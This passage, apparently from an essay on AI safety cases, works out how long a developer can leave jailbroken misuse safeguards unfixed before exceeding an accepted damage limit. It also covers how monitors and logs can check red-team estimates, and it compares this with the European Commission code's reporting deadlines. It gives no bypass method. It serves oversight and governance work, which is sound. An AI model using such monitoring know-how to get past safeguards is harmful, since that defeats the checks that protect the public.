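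It has less time if somebody publishes a method that anyone can copy, because the effort then drops to almost nothing overnight. Suppose the developer accepts $10 million of expected damage a year, and expects $2 million with working safeguards and $200 million without them. The number of days it can leave the safeguards broken before exceeding its annual limit is

365 × (limit − damage with safeguards) / (damage without safeguards − damage with safeguards)

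which is 365 × 8/198, or about 15 days. That includes the time it takes to notice the problem. If the monitors take five days to detect that people are using the method, staff have ten days left to block it or withdraw the model. The calculation assumes that damage builds up evenly, so it suits fraud better than a single catastrophic attack.

The $200 million figure depends on what the model can do without safeguards, which the developer can learn only from capability tests. If an update doubled it to $400 million, the developer would have about seven days instead of 15, but would still be planning for 15 if it had skipped the tests for that update.

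The developer can use logs to help check the rest of the argument. If monitors detect many more users getting past the safeguards than the red team's figure implied, the developer has overestimated how well its safeguards deter people. A lower count is not reassuring unless the developer knows what share of these users the monitors catch.

The European Commission's code requires some of the same elements. A developer must state the foreseeable conditions under which its safety case would no longer hold, and must update its report to regulators if one of them occurs. But if the developer didn't plan the change, it only has to finish the update within a reasonable time, whereas the code sets deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting serious incidents.
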